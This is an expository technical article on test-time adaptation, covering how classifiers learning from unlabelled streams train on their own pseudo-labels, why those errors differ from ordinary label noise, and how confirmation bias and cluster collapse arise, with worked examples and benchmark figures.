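# Errors in the labels a model gives itself when it learns from an unlabelled data stream

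## How a model learns from a stream without labels

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into kinds of vehicle or programs into harmful and harmless. Engineers usually train a classifier on examples that people have labelled, then deploy it without further training. In test-time adaptation, the deployed model keeps training on the unlabelled data it has to classify, so that it can follow changes in those data. Training needs targets, and without human labels the model mostly uses its own predictions, which are called pseudo-labels when used this way. Some pseudo-labels are wrong, and the model trained on them produces the next ones.

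Researchers had long used pseudo-labels, and the closely related technique of entropy minimisation, in ordinary training. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) applied entropy minimisation to a deployed model that has only its own weights and the incoming data. Interest in streams that keep changing rose sharply in 2022, according to the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026).

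For example, a fixed camera above a road might feed pictures to a model that sorts the traffic into cars, trucks, buses and bicycles. Its makers trained the model on clear daytime pictures, and the version they delivered is called the source model. When dusk falls, fog comes in or dust settles on the lens, the pictures differ from the training pictures. This difference is called a distribution shift, and it lowers the model's accuracy. Some of these conditions recur. Hoang, Vo and Do (2023) point out in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* that a surveillance camera goes through much the same lighting every day.

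Somebody could label the foggy pictures, but that takes time and money, and the fog may have lifted before the labels arrive. In other fields, the true label can't be known until later. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Csaba, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of patients after surgery, where doctors need weeks of checks before they can record a recovery or a complication. In its experiments, a model trained on true labels to work out where photographs were taken reached 20.3% accuracy when the labels came at once and 11.7% when they came 100 steps late. The paper also tested 12 methods that use the fresh unlabelled images, including test-time adaptation, and none beat plain training on the late labels with the same computing budget. So an operator who gets true labels, even late ones, has good reason to train on those first and to keep pseudo-labels for streams where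 true labels never come.

### One update, step by step

A batch of images arrives, often 64 or 128 of them. The model turns each image into a list of probabilities, one per class. The prediction becomes the training target. A loss function measures how far the model's output lies from that target, and the weights move a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_t;\theta_t)$$

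Here $\theta_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $x_t$ for the batch and $\alpha$ for the step size. The model then labels the next batch with the new weights. In the standard setting that Maharana and colleagues describe, the model gets no true labels, has no access to its original training data, usually makes one pass over each batch and is never reset to its starting weights.

Methods differ in whether the model answers before or after it updates. With Tent, the model answers each batch before updating on it, so a batch can affect only the answers to later batches. In the setup of Hoang and colleagues, the model adapts to a batch before giving its final answers on it, so a bad update can harm the answers for that same batch.

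Suppose the camera photographs a truck in fog, and the model gives car 0.7, truck 0.2 and bus 0.1. A hard pseudo-label keeps only the winner: car 1, everything else 0. A soft pseudo-label keeps the whole list, doubt included. The usual loss for both is cross-entropy, which compares a target $q$ with a prediction $p$ over the classes $c$:

$$\ell(q,p) = -\sum_c q_c \log p_c$$

With the hard label the loss is $-\log 0.7$, or about 0.36. Now put the prediction itself in the place of the target. The formula becomes

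$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

and this is the entropy of the prediction, about 0.80 in the example. It is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class, and largest when it spreads the probability evenly. Tent minimises exactly this quantity. To minimise entropy is therefore to train on one's own soft labels.

If the software computes the soft label and then holds it fixed, the target equals the prediction, so the gradient of the cross-entropy is zero and the model learns nothing. Tent lets the target change with the prediction, which gives a nonzero gradient. For the raw score of class $c$, before the conversion to probabilities, the gradient is $-p_c(\log p_c + H)$. In the example, a step of gradient descent raises the score for car and lowers the scores for truck and bus, in proportion to 0.31, 0.16 and 0.15. With the hard label, the corresponding figures are 0.30, 0.20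 and 0.10. The two methods make almost the same update, and both raise the wrong score, since the vehicle was a truck.

The resemblance has a theoretical basis. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) credits Goyal and colleagues with a general framework that unifies pseudo-labelling with entropy minimisation for classifiers trained with cross-entropy. Methods that hold a soft label fixed must get it from a source other than the current prediction. Many use a slowly changing copy of the model, the teacher, to supply targets for the copy being trained, the student. Some average the teacher's predictions over several altered versions of the same image.

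Wang and colleagues found that on corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy were more often right, which suggests why minimising entropy might help. This pattern holds only on average, so a low-entropy prediction for a particular image, such as the truck in the fog, can still be wrong. They also saw that minimising entropy on a single image has a trivial solution, which is to assign all the probability to the class that is already most likely. They therefore minimise entropy over a whole batch, using weights that all the images share. This makes the trivial solution harder to reach but doesn't remove it, because a model that predicts "car" for every image with full certainty also has zero entropy.

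### Which weights change

Tent leaves more than 99% of the weights alone. It works on the batch-normalisation layers, which many image networks contain. Such a layer takes each channel of the network's internal signal, subtracts a mean $\mu$, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad x' = \gamma\bar{x} + \beta$$

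In a frozen model, the batch-normalisation statistics $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the training data, so they no longer match the input in fog. Tent discards them and computes new ones from each incoming batch, which requires no labels. It uses the entropy to update only $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small corrupted photographs, most of the gain came from the new statistics. The unadapted network got 40.8% of the images wrong, and new statistics alone cut this to 17.3%. Adding hard pseudo-labels for the confident predictions brought the error to 15.7%, and Tent reached 14.3%. Self-training therefore removed only about three more points, but it added all of the risk of learning from wrong labels. In this 2020 test, the models could go through the images before answering. On the larger images of ImageNet-C, which the models handled as a stream, the error was 49.9% with new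 statistics and 44.0% with Tent. The new statistics can also go wrong, because a batch that consists almost entirely of trucks gives a mean that describes trucks rather than the full range of images.

Other methods train small added modules or the entire network. Niu and colleagues advise updating the smallest part of the model that can capture the expected shift, because a wider update can correct more but also do more damage.

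### What can change in the stream

Let $x$ be the input and $y$ its true class. Fog changes the inputs, $P(x)$, but not the correct class for a given picture, $P(y \mid x)$. This is covariate shift, the only kind of shift that most methods address. At four in the morning the road may carry mostly trucks, so the class frequencies $P(y)$ change even though trucks look the same as before. This is label shift. Electric scooters might also appear, which are not among the model's classes. Maharana and colleagues call the arrival of new classes semantic shift and treat it as a separate problem. It harms self-training because every pseudo-label the model can give a scooter is wrong.

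The correct labels can also change while the images look the same, which researchers call concept drift or concept shift. This would happen if the city started counting pick-ups as trucks instead of cars.

When concept drift is arbitrary and unknown, "no valid learning strategies can exist" without labels, according to *Self-Supervised Learning from Incrementally Drifting Data Streams* by Vaquet, Vaquet and colleagues. Suppose two cities have identical traffic, but only one has reclassified its pick-ups. Any procedure that uses pictures alone makes the same updates in both cities, so it must be wrong in at least one. It also cannot detect the reclassification. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports a test of this point on two kinds of risk decision. When only the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, none of the label-free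 warning signals changed at all.

Self-labelling needs an assumption about the drift. Vaquet and colleagues assume that the inputs move at a speed of at most $L$, and that the model uses only samples from a recent window of length $w$. Drift can then change the distance between two samples in the window by at most $wL$. If the gap between classes is wide compared with $wL$, close neighbours in the window still share a class, so a label copied from them is probably right.

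A 2024 study tested this with a nearest-neighbour classifier that received no true labels after deployment. On light spectra of sugar and coffee, with a realistic sensor drift added, accuracy was 64% without updates, 89% when the model learned from all its own labels, and 94% when it learned from true labels. On simulated leaks in a water network, the figures were 58%, 63% and 94%. Some leaks barely alter the pressure, so the gap between the classes is too small for the assumption to hold. Even an idealised version that trained only on its correct self-labels, which no real system can do, reached only 74% on the leak data.

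Nobody knows in advance whether fog on a road camera is more like the spectra or the leaks. Niu and colleagues conclude that theoretical guarantees exist only for particular objectives and kinds of stream, so other cases have to be tested.

### The test streams

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, from which most of the tests derive. ImageNet-C takes the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, and applies 15 kinds of damage, including sensor noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C does the same to 10,000 much smaller images in ten classes. Experiments on small images take less computation, but an earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*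 (2018), found that their results do not predict robustness on larger images.

To turn a set of corrupted images such as ImageNet-C into a stream, testers put the 15 corruptions at the highest severity one after another and let the model adapt without resetting it. Streams with the same name can differ in length. Many tests on ImageNet-C use 5,000 images per corruption, while others use all 50,000.

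| Stream | Images | Error of the unadapted model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, one pass | 150,000 | 43.5% |
| ImageNet-C, one pass | 75,000 or 750,000 | 82.0% |
| CIFAR-10-C, 20 passes | 3 million | 43.5% |
| CCC, one run | 7.5 million | about 66%, 83% or 98%, by difficulty |

The 20 passes come from Hoang and colleagues, who ran ImageNet-C the same way. The same conditions recur, as night does for the camera, so if the error on fog is higher at the twentieth visit than at the second, the fog itself is not the cause. Hoang and colleagues also arranged the images so that a few classes dominate each batch, as in real video, which makes the test considerably harder.

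Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC) because they thought a single pass was too short and too uneven. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so a fall in accuracy halfway through a pass might only mean that a hard one has begun. In CCC, every image carries two corruptions. One fades out in small steps while the other grows, and then a new one starts to replace it. To keep the difficulty constant, they first measured the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50, a standard image network, on every combination of corruptions, which took 463 million test images. Each run then follows a sequence of combinations that keeps that network's accuracy near 34%, 17% or 2%. Three difficulties, three speeds of change and three random orders give 27 runs.

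The baseline is the source model without adaptation. It needs no extra computation, its accuracy on fog does not depend on what came before the fog, and an operator can always choose it by switching adaptation off. An adapting model can end up less accurate than this baseline. The comparison only makes sense when both start from the same network, though. On the middle difficulty of CCC, an unadapted ResNet-50 got 17.3% right, and the best adaptation method in the 2023 tests raised that to 38.9%. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, got 42.0% without adaptation.

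Testers can make these comparisons because they have the true labels, which they use only for scoring. Whoever runs the road camera doesn't have the true labels, so they can't check directly whether the adapted model is still the more accurate one.

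## How errors in a model's own labels differ from ordinary label noise

Researchers have built many methods for training on labels that human annotators or web searches got wrong. Most of these methods make assumptions about how the errors are distributed, and the errors a model makes in its own pseudo-labels are distributed differently.

### Three kinds of label noise

Let $y$ be the true class of a sample $x$ and $\tilde{y}$ the label it carries in training. Luo, Chen and colleagues, in *A Theoretical Perspective on Streaming Noisy Data with Distribution Shift*, describe the noise by the chance that a sample of class $i$ receives label $j$:

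$$T_{ij}(x) = P(\tilde{y}=j \mid y=i, x)$$

Random noise, also known as symmetric noise, has the same $T$ for every sample and spreads the errors evenly, so with noise rate $\eta$ and $K$ classes, each wrong class gets a share of $\eta/(K-1)$. Under class-dependent or asymmetric noise, $T$ is still the same for every sample, but some pairs of classes get mixed up more than others. *Contrastive Learning Improves Model Robustness Under Label Noise* (Ghosh and Lan, 2021) simulated this on CIFAR-10 by relabelling some trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes and deer as horses, and by exchanging cat with dog. Under input-dependent noise, $T$ differs from sample to sample, so a truck in fog can be much more likely to be mislabelled than a truck in sunshine. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) treats class-dependent and input-dependent noise as more realistic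 than random noise. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) adds open-set noise, where the true class is missing from the model's list, as with the electric scooters.

The same noise rate can mean different things in different papers. When Luo and colleagues corrupt a label, they always replace it with a different one, so 90% random noise on ten classes leaves 10% of the labels correct. Ghosh and Lan let the random draw return the true class, so the same rate leaves 19% correct.

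### Why a model's own errors depend on the input

A frozen classifier gives the same picture the same label every time. If each picture has exactly one true class, that label is either always right or always wrong, so the noise rate for that picture is 0 or 1. Ten people labelling a picture of a truck in fog would probably give several different answers, and a majority of them might be right, but a model that mistakes the truck for a car will answer "car" all ten times.

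*Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) compared uniform and input-dependent label noise by corrupting the labels of the same data ten times and counting how often each item received a wrong label. Uniform noise affected all items in a class about equally. Input-dependent noise, generated with a language model, repeatedly affected the same items, and a trained model was also more uncertain about those items. Pseudo-labels are a natural source of input-dependent noise, so researchers use them to create it deliberately. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) describes doing this with a set of different classifiers as annotators.

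The errors are also concentrated in particular classes. Yi, Xu and colleagues (2023) report in *When Source-Free Domain Adaptation Meets Learning with Noisy Labels* how a network trained on synthetic images of 12 kinds of object performed on real ones. It got 84.6% of the trains and 82.2% of the motorcycles right, but only 8.0% of the trucks and 6.3% of the knives. The average over the classes was 46.6%.

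Pseudo-label errors can also change during training, whereas a human annotator's wrong label stays on its sample until somebody corrects it. *DMT* (2020) points out that when a model labels data while it trains, its errors change after every update, but labels computed once in advance keep the same errors throughout. In the notation above, $T$ depends on the current weights $\theta_t$ as well as on $x$, so an estimate of $T$ made before an update is out of date after it. Updates can make the labels more or less accurate. In *When Normality Shifts* (2026), which adapts detectors of anomalies in tabular data, pseudo-label accuracy on four datasets rose and fell over the first rounds instead of declining steadily.

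### The same 200 errors in different places

Suppose the road camera's model sorts vehicles into ten classes and labels 1,000 pictures, 100 of each class. It gets 200 wrong, a noise rate of 20%.

If the errors fall at random, about 80 of the 100 trucks are labelled "truck", and the labels of the remaining 20 are spread over the other nine classes, about two in each. A student that learns the most common label among similar pictures, without memorising individual pictures, will get all ten classes right despite the 200 wrong labels in the training set.

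Now suppose the same 200 errors fall on the trucks and buses, and the model labels every one of them a car. The other eight classes are labelled correctly. Of the 300 pictures labelled "car", 100 show cars, and no picture is labelled "truck" or "bus". A student that fits these labels perfectly reaches 80% accuracy, the same as the model that produced them.

Counting errors class by class does not always reveal the problem. Suppose 20 of the 100 vehicles in each class passed in thick fog and the model mislabelled them all. Every class then has 80 right labels, just as with random noise. But every label on a foggy picture is wrong, and a student whose features separate fog from clear weather will learn the errors.

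The mathematics of noise-robust training shows why the arrangement matters. Ghosh and Lan give the condition for a loss to withstand random noise, which is that its values over all $K$ possible labels add up to a constant $C$. The mean absolute error has this property, and cross-entropy does not. Averaged over the random errors, the loss for a sample of class $y$ is

$$(1-\eta)\,\ell(y) + \frac{\eta}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq y}\ell(k) = \left(1-\frac{\eta K}{K-1}\right)\ell(y) + \frac{\eta C}{K-1}$$

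The right-hand side is the loss on the true label times a number, plus a constant. As long as the number is positive, minimising the noisy loss also minimises the clean one. It is positive when $\eta < 1 - 1/K$, or below 90% with ten classes. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) states this limit for random noise. For class-dependent noise the limit is one half. The trucks and buses exceed both limits because the noise rate within those two classes is 100%, even though the overall rate is 20%.

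In experiments, the pattern of label errors can matter more than their number. Ghosh and Lan first trained a network's features without labels, then trained the whole network on noisy labels with ordinary cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy was 59.8% with 80% random noise but 54.3% with only 40% noise when every wrong label came from a related class. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the two conditions gave similar accuracy, at 88.8% and 88.4%.

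### Noise without an upper limit

Methods for ordinary label noise usually assume that the noise is bounded, meaning that for every input the right label is more likely than any wrong one. This is plausible for human annotators, who may confuse a pick-up with a car but seldom do so nearly every time. Yi and colleagues prove that the assumption fails for labels from a source model after a distribution shift. They study source-free domain adaptation, in which a model adapts to new unlabelled data without its original training data. Unlike with a stream, the model can go through the new data many times.

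Their proof uses two classes of equal size, each a round cloud of points with the same spread $\sigma$. The source model draws its boundary halfway between the clouds. Both clouds then move by the same amount, but the boundary stays in place. For example, if the centres are at $-2$ and $+2$ on a line, with $\sigma = 1$ and the boundary at 0, the model mislabels 2.3% of the points. After a shift of $+2$, the centres are at 0 and 4, half of the first class is past the boundary, and the error rate is 25%. A point at 1 now belongs to the first class with a probability of 98%, but the model always assigns it to the second. About 17% of all points lie between 0 and 1, where the model's labels are wrong at least 98% of the time.

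The theorem states this for any number of dimensions $d$. For a small $\delta$ such as 0.01, there is a region in which the pseudo-label is wrong with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, provided that the shift, measured as a fraction $\alpha$ of the distance between the centres, satisfies

$$\alpha > \frac{1}{d}\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$$

With 1,000 dimensions a shift of half a percent is enough, and Yi and colleagues conclude that real networks easily meet the condition. However, the proof places the centres one standard deviation apart in every dimension, so in 1,000 dimensions they are about 32 standard deviations apart, and after a tiny shift the region exists but contains practically no data. Its share of the data becomes substantial only when the shift is large. *Safe-Subspace Pseudo-Label Refinement for Source-Free Graph Domain Adaptation* (2026) raises the related objection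 that the theorem assumes a highly structured shift of the whole dataset, so it doesn't show that pseudo-labels are unsafe everywhere. The theorem proves that unbounded noise can arise, but the 6.3% accuracy on knives is better evidence that something close to it does arise in practice.

The robust losses lose their guarantee where noise is unbounded. Yi and colleagues prove that the best solution under the noisy labels disagrees with the true labels throughout such a region, again with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. For example, if nearly all the trucks in some region carry the label "car", the mean absolute error is lowest when the model calls them all cars.

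Some newer theories allow the noise to depend on the input but still require the labels to carry information beyond what the input provides. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires, for two classes, that the probabilities of mislabelling each class add up to less than one at every input. With a frozen classifier they add up to exactly one, because it always outputs the same class for a given input. The probability of mislabelling is therefore zero for samples of that class and one for samples of the other.

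Yi and colleagues then tested how much this matters by letting source models label four image collections and training on those fixed labels. Three robust losses (generalised cross-entropy, symmetric cross-entropy and one based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence) did better than plain cross-entropy, as did a method that corrects labels after each pass through the data. All four did worse than early-learning regularisation, a penalty that keeps the prediction for each image close to the running average of the model's earlier predictions for it, although the Jensen–Shannon loss had beaten early-learning regularisation on ordinary noisy datasets. Adding the robust losses to two existing adaptation methods brought only marginal gains. Yi and colleagues suspect that pseudo-labels contain a mixture of bounded and unbounded noise, and that the robust losses deal only with the bounded part.

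Early-learning regularisation works because networks tend to fit the general pattern before the wrong labels. Yi and colleagues prove that this early phase also exists under unbounded noise, if at most half of the samples have wrong labels and the classes form tight enough clusters. However, their networks began to memorise the source model's errors within a few batches, much sooner than with ordinary noise, so correcting the labels once per pass came too late. Self-training with this regularisation raised the average accuracy on the 12 object classes from 46.6% to 74.6%. Accuracy on knives rose from 6.3% to 97.1%, so a class can recover even when nearly all its labels start out wrong, but accuracy on trucks fell from 8.0% to 4.3%. The method also keeps a running average for each image, which requires the same image to come back, and a road camera's model usually gets each picture once.

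### Why a small loss no longer identifies good labels

A popular way to handle ordinary label noise is to train only on samples with a small loss. Suppose an annotator has labelled a clear picture of a truck as a car, and the model gives truck a probability of 0.8 and car 0.1. The loss on the given label is $-\log 0.1$, or 2.30. With the right label it would be 0.22. The method works because the label and the prediction come from different sources, so a large loss means that they conflict.

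A pseudo-label comes from the prediction itself. *Self-Tuning for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2021) writes the self-training loss with the model's top class as the label and the probability of that class, $z$, as the confidence. If the same prediction supplies the label and the loss, then

$$\ell = -\log p_{\hat{y}} = -\log \max_c p_c = -\log z$$

The loss now depends only on the confidence. Keeping samples with a loss below $\tau$ means keeping those with a confidence above $e^{-\tau}$, and keeping the half of the batch with the smallest loss means keeping the most confident half. The foggy truck that the model calls a car with probability 0.7 has a loss of 0.36, while a real car that it recognises with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. A loss cut-off of 0.5 therefore keeps the wrong label and discards the right one, just as a confidence threshold of 0.61 would.

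Selecting low-loss samples regains some value when the loss comes from a different prediction than the one that produced the label. *Semi-supervised learning by selective training with pseudo labels via confidence estimation* (2021) applies a confidence threshold first and then computes the loss on altered versions of the samples, so a label that passes the threshold can still be rejected if the alteration changes the prediction. *When Normality Shifts* used two small networks that select low-loss samples together, and the average result over 15 datasets was best when they discarded 40% of the samples. Such a check adds more when the two predictions make different errors. If two copies of one source model both classify a truck in fog as a car, both will assign that label a small loss.

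### Streams whose given labels are wrong

Other researchers also train models on changing streams with many wrong labels, but those labels come from outside the model. They mainly try to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier skills as it trains on new data. Their usual remedy is to keep a small memory of past samples and train the model on them again.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay*, found that wrong labels in this memory make forgetting worse. In their CIFAR-10 tests, classes arrive two at a time and the memory holds 500 images. Their method trains the main network without labels, so that it represents altered versions of the same image similarly and different images differently. It then links the images under each label by similarity and keeps those at the centre of the largest cluster, which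 it assumes are correctly labelled. Only these images are used to train the final classifier. At 40% random noise, this filter removed 70.5% of the wrong labels. A filter based on how samples behave during training removed 24.0%, apparently because it needs more than a few hundred images. Final accuracy was 43.0%, against 25.5% for the best rival, which also used 1,000 correctly labelled images. On photographs with real web labels, however, the method was more accurate without the filter (48.0%) than with it (40.0%).

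The label-free half of this design also works with pseudo-labels, because it uses no labels that could be wrong. The filter works less well with them. In the example with trucks and buses, the 300 pictures labelled "car" form three groups of 100, and nothing shows which group contains the real cars.

*Online Continual Learning on a Contaminated Data Stream with Blurry Task Boundaries* (Bang, Koh and colleagues, 2022) lets classes recur during the stream and chooses samples for memory by two criteria, a small loss on the given label and little similarity to the samples already stored. With 40% random label noise on CIFAR-10, this method reached 59.2% accuracy, against 50.9% for the best of twelve rival combinations. With 40% class-dependent noise, it led by only 47.1% to 46.9%. With pseudo-labels, the small-loss criterion would favour samples on which the model is confident.

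Luo and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of noise types. Their stream shows seven kinds of object, first as sketches, then as cartoons, paintings and photographs, and 40% of the labels are wrong. Accuracy on all four styles at the end was as follows:

| Method | Random noise | Class-dependent noise | Input-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training on each new batch | 27.9% | 37.0% | 26.9% |
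| Robust loss (ϵ-Softmax) | 53.1% | 45.9% | 25.5% |
| Small-loss selection by two networks (Co-teaching) | 60.1% | 57.2% | 43.5% |
| Estimate of the noise for each input (CNLDD) | 62.2% | 58.8% | 60.9% |

Under input-dependent noise, the robust loss did no better than plain training. Small-loss selection kept part of its advantage, and only Luo and colleagues' own method, CNLDD, maintained its performance. On a two-class set of yearbook portraits, however, small-loss selection scored 70.6% under both random and input-dependent noise. Still, the type of noise in a test can determine which method looks good, and some recent work uses only the easiest type. For example, *UFO* (2026), a method for streams of graph data, adds only symmetric noise to its training labels.

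CNLDD estimates $T(x)$ by comparing each sample's label with those of its two nearest neighbours, assuming that all three share a true class. If the labels differ, at least one must be wrong. This works when annotators make mistakes independently on neighbouring pictures. A classifier tends to give similar pictures the same label, so its errors on them agree and look like correct answers. Yi and colleagues found that in every class of the 12-object test, a large share of an image's neighbours carried a pseudo-label that was wrong for that image, in some cases with a confidence above 0.75. *ErrorEraser* (2025) looks for wrong labels by estimating how densely the data lie, then erases what the model learned from them. It also relies on wrong labels looking unusual among the data.

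In practice the two kinds of stream overlap. Luo and colleagues note that fraud detection has to respond quickly, so older models label most new transactions. Those labels are treated as given, but they contain a classifier's errors. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-supervised Drifted Stream Learning with Short Lookback*, studied a stream with true labels only at the start and pseudo-labels from then on. They argue that once the data have drifted, the old classifier's labels are biased, and retraining on them passes the errors on. Their method reassigns each new sample to the nearest class centre and recomputes the centres until they settle. It then adjusts the centres to fit a representation of the classes learned from the first true labels, which are still the only labels that did not come from the model.

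## How one wrong label leads to the next

### One update on one wrong label

Suppose the road camera's model only has to choose between car and truck, and gives a truck in fog a probability of 0.60 for car and 0.40 for truck. Its pseudo-label is "car". Training changes the raw scores, or logits. With cross-entropy, the gradient for each score is the predicted probability minus the target, so it is 0.60 − 1 = −0.40 for car and 0.40 − 0 = 0.40 for truck. A gradient step of size one raises the score for car by 0.40 and lowers the score for truck by 0.40. The gap between the two scores grows from 0.41 to 1.21, and the new probability of car is

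$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.21}} \approx 0.77$$

The model is now much more confident in the wrong answer, although it has received no new information about the vehicle. If the same picture came back, a second step would raise the probability of car to 0.84 and a third to 0.88. Entropy minimisation also raises this probability but starts more slowly here, reaching 0.65 after the first step.

One training step on the true label, "truck", would undo the damage by lowering the probability of "car" from 0.77 to 0.42. The picture's own pseudo-label can never provide this correction, because both methods raise the probability of whichever class is already highest. Any correction has to come from other pictures.

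The classifier uses the same weights for every picture. In its last layer, the score for a class is the product of that class's weights and the picture's features, which are the numbers the network computes to describe the picture. A step on one picture adds a multiple of its features to the weights, so it changes every other picture's scores in proportion to how similar the two pictures' features are. If the similarity $s$ is 1 for identical features and 0 for unrelated ones, the step above widens the gap between the car and truck scores by $0.8s$ for any other picture.

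Suppose the model correctly labels a second truck in fog, giving it a probability of 0.55 for truck and 0.45 for car. If this truck's similarity to the first is 0.6, the update on the first truck raises the second truck's probability of car to 0.57, and its next pseudo-label is "car". Any similarity above 0.25 would have flipped the label.

The shared weights can also repair an error. Suppose the first truck is in a batch with three trucks like the second one, all with correct pseudo-labels, and the step adds up the four gradients. The probability the model gives to the first truck being a car then falls from 0.60 to 0.40, and its next label is right. With only one such neighbour, the probability still rises to 0.66. The outcome depends on how many similar pictures have correct labels, and there may be few when the errors are concentrated in one class or one kind of weather.

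### Confirmation bias

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, gave an early detailed account of a network fitting its own wrong labels, which they call confirmation bias. They studied semi-supervised learning, where only a few images have true labels. They trained their network for ten passes on the labelled images, then for 400 passes on all the images. After each of the 400 passes, they replaced the soft pseudo-labels with the network's latest predictions.

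On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images, this simple pseudo-labelling procedure had an error of 11.4%, against 19.3% for training on the labelled images alone. With 500 labelled images, its error was 52.4%, against 43.6% without pseudo-labels. These comparisons are rough, because the runs without pseudo-labels used extra image alterations and different test images. Still, the procedure apparently lowered the error when the model's first pseudo-labels were fairly good and raised it when they were poor.

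Arazo and colleagues also measured how certain the network was about the images it got wrong. For the $M_t$ wrong predictions after pass $t$, with $K$ classes and predicted probabilities $p_c$, the measure is

$$r_t = -\frac{1}{M_t}\sum_{m=1}^{M_t}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p_c(x_m)$$

It is lowest when the network spreads its probability evenly, and it grows as the probabilities of some classes approach zero. For the truck in the first example, one step raises it from 0.71 to 0.86. In the experiments it rose sharply during training.

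Researchers have tested two ways to keep a network from reinforcing its own wrong labels. Mixup discourages extreme confidence by training the network on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion. A picture that is 70% truck and 30% bus has the target 0.7 truck and 0.3 bus. The other method guarantees a minimum number of labelled images in each batch of 100, because a random batch contains only about one when the whole set has 500 labelled images.

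| Training on CIFAR-10 | Error with 500 labels | Error with 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pseudo-labelling | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

Raising the minimum to 64 labelled images per batch increased the error with 500 labels to 19.4%. How well the remedies worked also depended on the network. A different architecture still had an error of 29.5% with both remedies, because it fitted the wrong pseudo-labels without properly learning the labelled images. Randomly switching off parts of the network and varying the colours of the images reduced the error to 10.9%.

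Later work found the same problem in stronger methods. *Self-Tuning for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* tested FixMatch, a widely used pseudo-labelling method, on bird photographs, 15% of which were labelled. As the number of species rose from 10 to 200, the pseudo-labels became less accurate and test accuracy dropped rapidly. In *CLS*, Yao, Shen and colleagues (2022) trained two networks that exchange their confident labels, so that neither learns only from its own labels.

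A model learning from an unlabelled stream usually has no true labels, so it cannot guarantee a minimum number of them in each batch. It could still use mixup, but with 500 labels, mixup alone left more than twice the error of mixup combined with a minimum number of true labels per batch.

### Two clusters that merge

Hoang and colleagues analysed error accumulation in a model simple enough to solve by hand. Each sample is a single number $X$ from one of two classes, whose shares of the data are $p_0$ and $p_1$. Samples from class 0 follow a bell curve around the mean $\mu_0$, and samples from class 1 follow one around $\mu_1$. The classifier keeps an estimated mean and variance for each class and assigns a sample to the class under which it is more likely. These estimates start out exactly right and the data distribution never changes, so if the classifier gets worse, self-training is the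 cause.

After each batch, the classifier moves the estimated mean of each class that it assigned towards the average of the samples that received that label, at an update rate $\alpha$:

$$\hat\mu_{y,t} = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\mu_{y,t-1} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[X_t \mid \hat Y_t = y]$$

Here $\hat Y_t$ is the pseudo-label. The variances follow the same rule. Hoang and colleagues then disturb the labels by turning some correct 1s into 0s. The disturbance works in one direction only, so in the analysis every sample labelled 1 really belongs to class 1. The error rate is

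$$\epsilon_t = \Pr(Y_t = 1 \mid \hat Y_t = 0)$$

The paper calls $\epsilon$ the false negative rate. That term usually means the share of true 1s that a classifier labels 0, but the paper uses it for the share of samples labelled 0 that are really 1s. If each class has 500 of 1,000 samples and $\epsilon = 10\%$, the classifier labels 556 samples 0, and 56 of those labels are wrong. The highest possible value of $\epsilon$ is $p_1$, or 50% in this example, which occurs when the classifier labels everything 0.

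The samples labelled 0 now have the average $(1-\epsilon)\mu_0 + \epsilon\mu_1$, so the estimated mean of class 0 drifts towards class 1. Let $d_t$ be the expected distance from that estimate to $\mu_1$. The theorem states that

$$d_t - d_{t-1} \le \alpha\, p_0\left(|\mu_0-\mu_1| - \frac{d_{t-1}}{1-\epsilon_t}\right)$$

The distance shrinks whenever the bracket is negative, which gives the condition for collapse:

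$$p_1 \ge \epsilon_t > 1 - \frac{d_{t-1}}{|\mu_0-\mu_1|}$$

This has to hold for long enough, with an error rate that does not fall and eventually reaches $p_1$.

Suppose the class means are 0 and 2, the classes are equally common and the update rate is 0.05. The distance from the estimated mean of class 0 to the true mean of class 1 starts at 2. With a constant error rate of 10%, the first update changes this distance by 0.05 × 0.5 × (2 − 2/0.9), or about −0.006. After 100 updates the distance is 1.81, and it settles at 1.8, where further updates leave it unchanged. In general, with a constant error rate $\epsilon$, it settles at $(1-\epsilon)$ times the original distance. A constant 10% of wrong labels therefore moves the estimate from 0 to 0.2 and no further, however long the stream runs. The estimate keeps moving only if the error rate keeps rising. If the rate climbs to 50%, the distance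 falls to 1 and the estimate reaches 1, the mean of all the data. The variance grows to 2, so the cluster for class 0 has spread over both classes.

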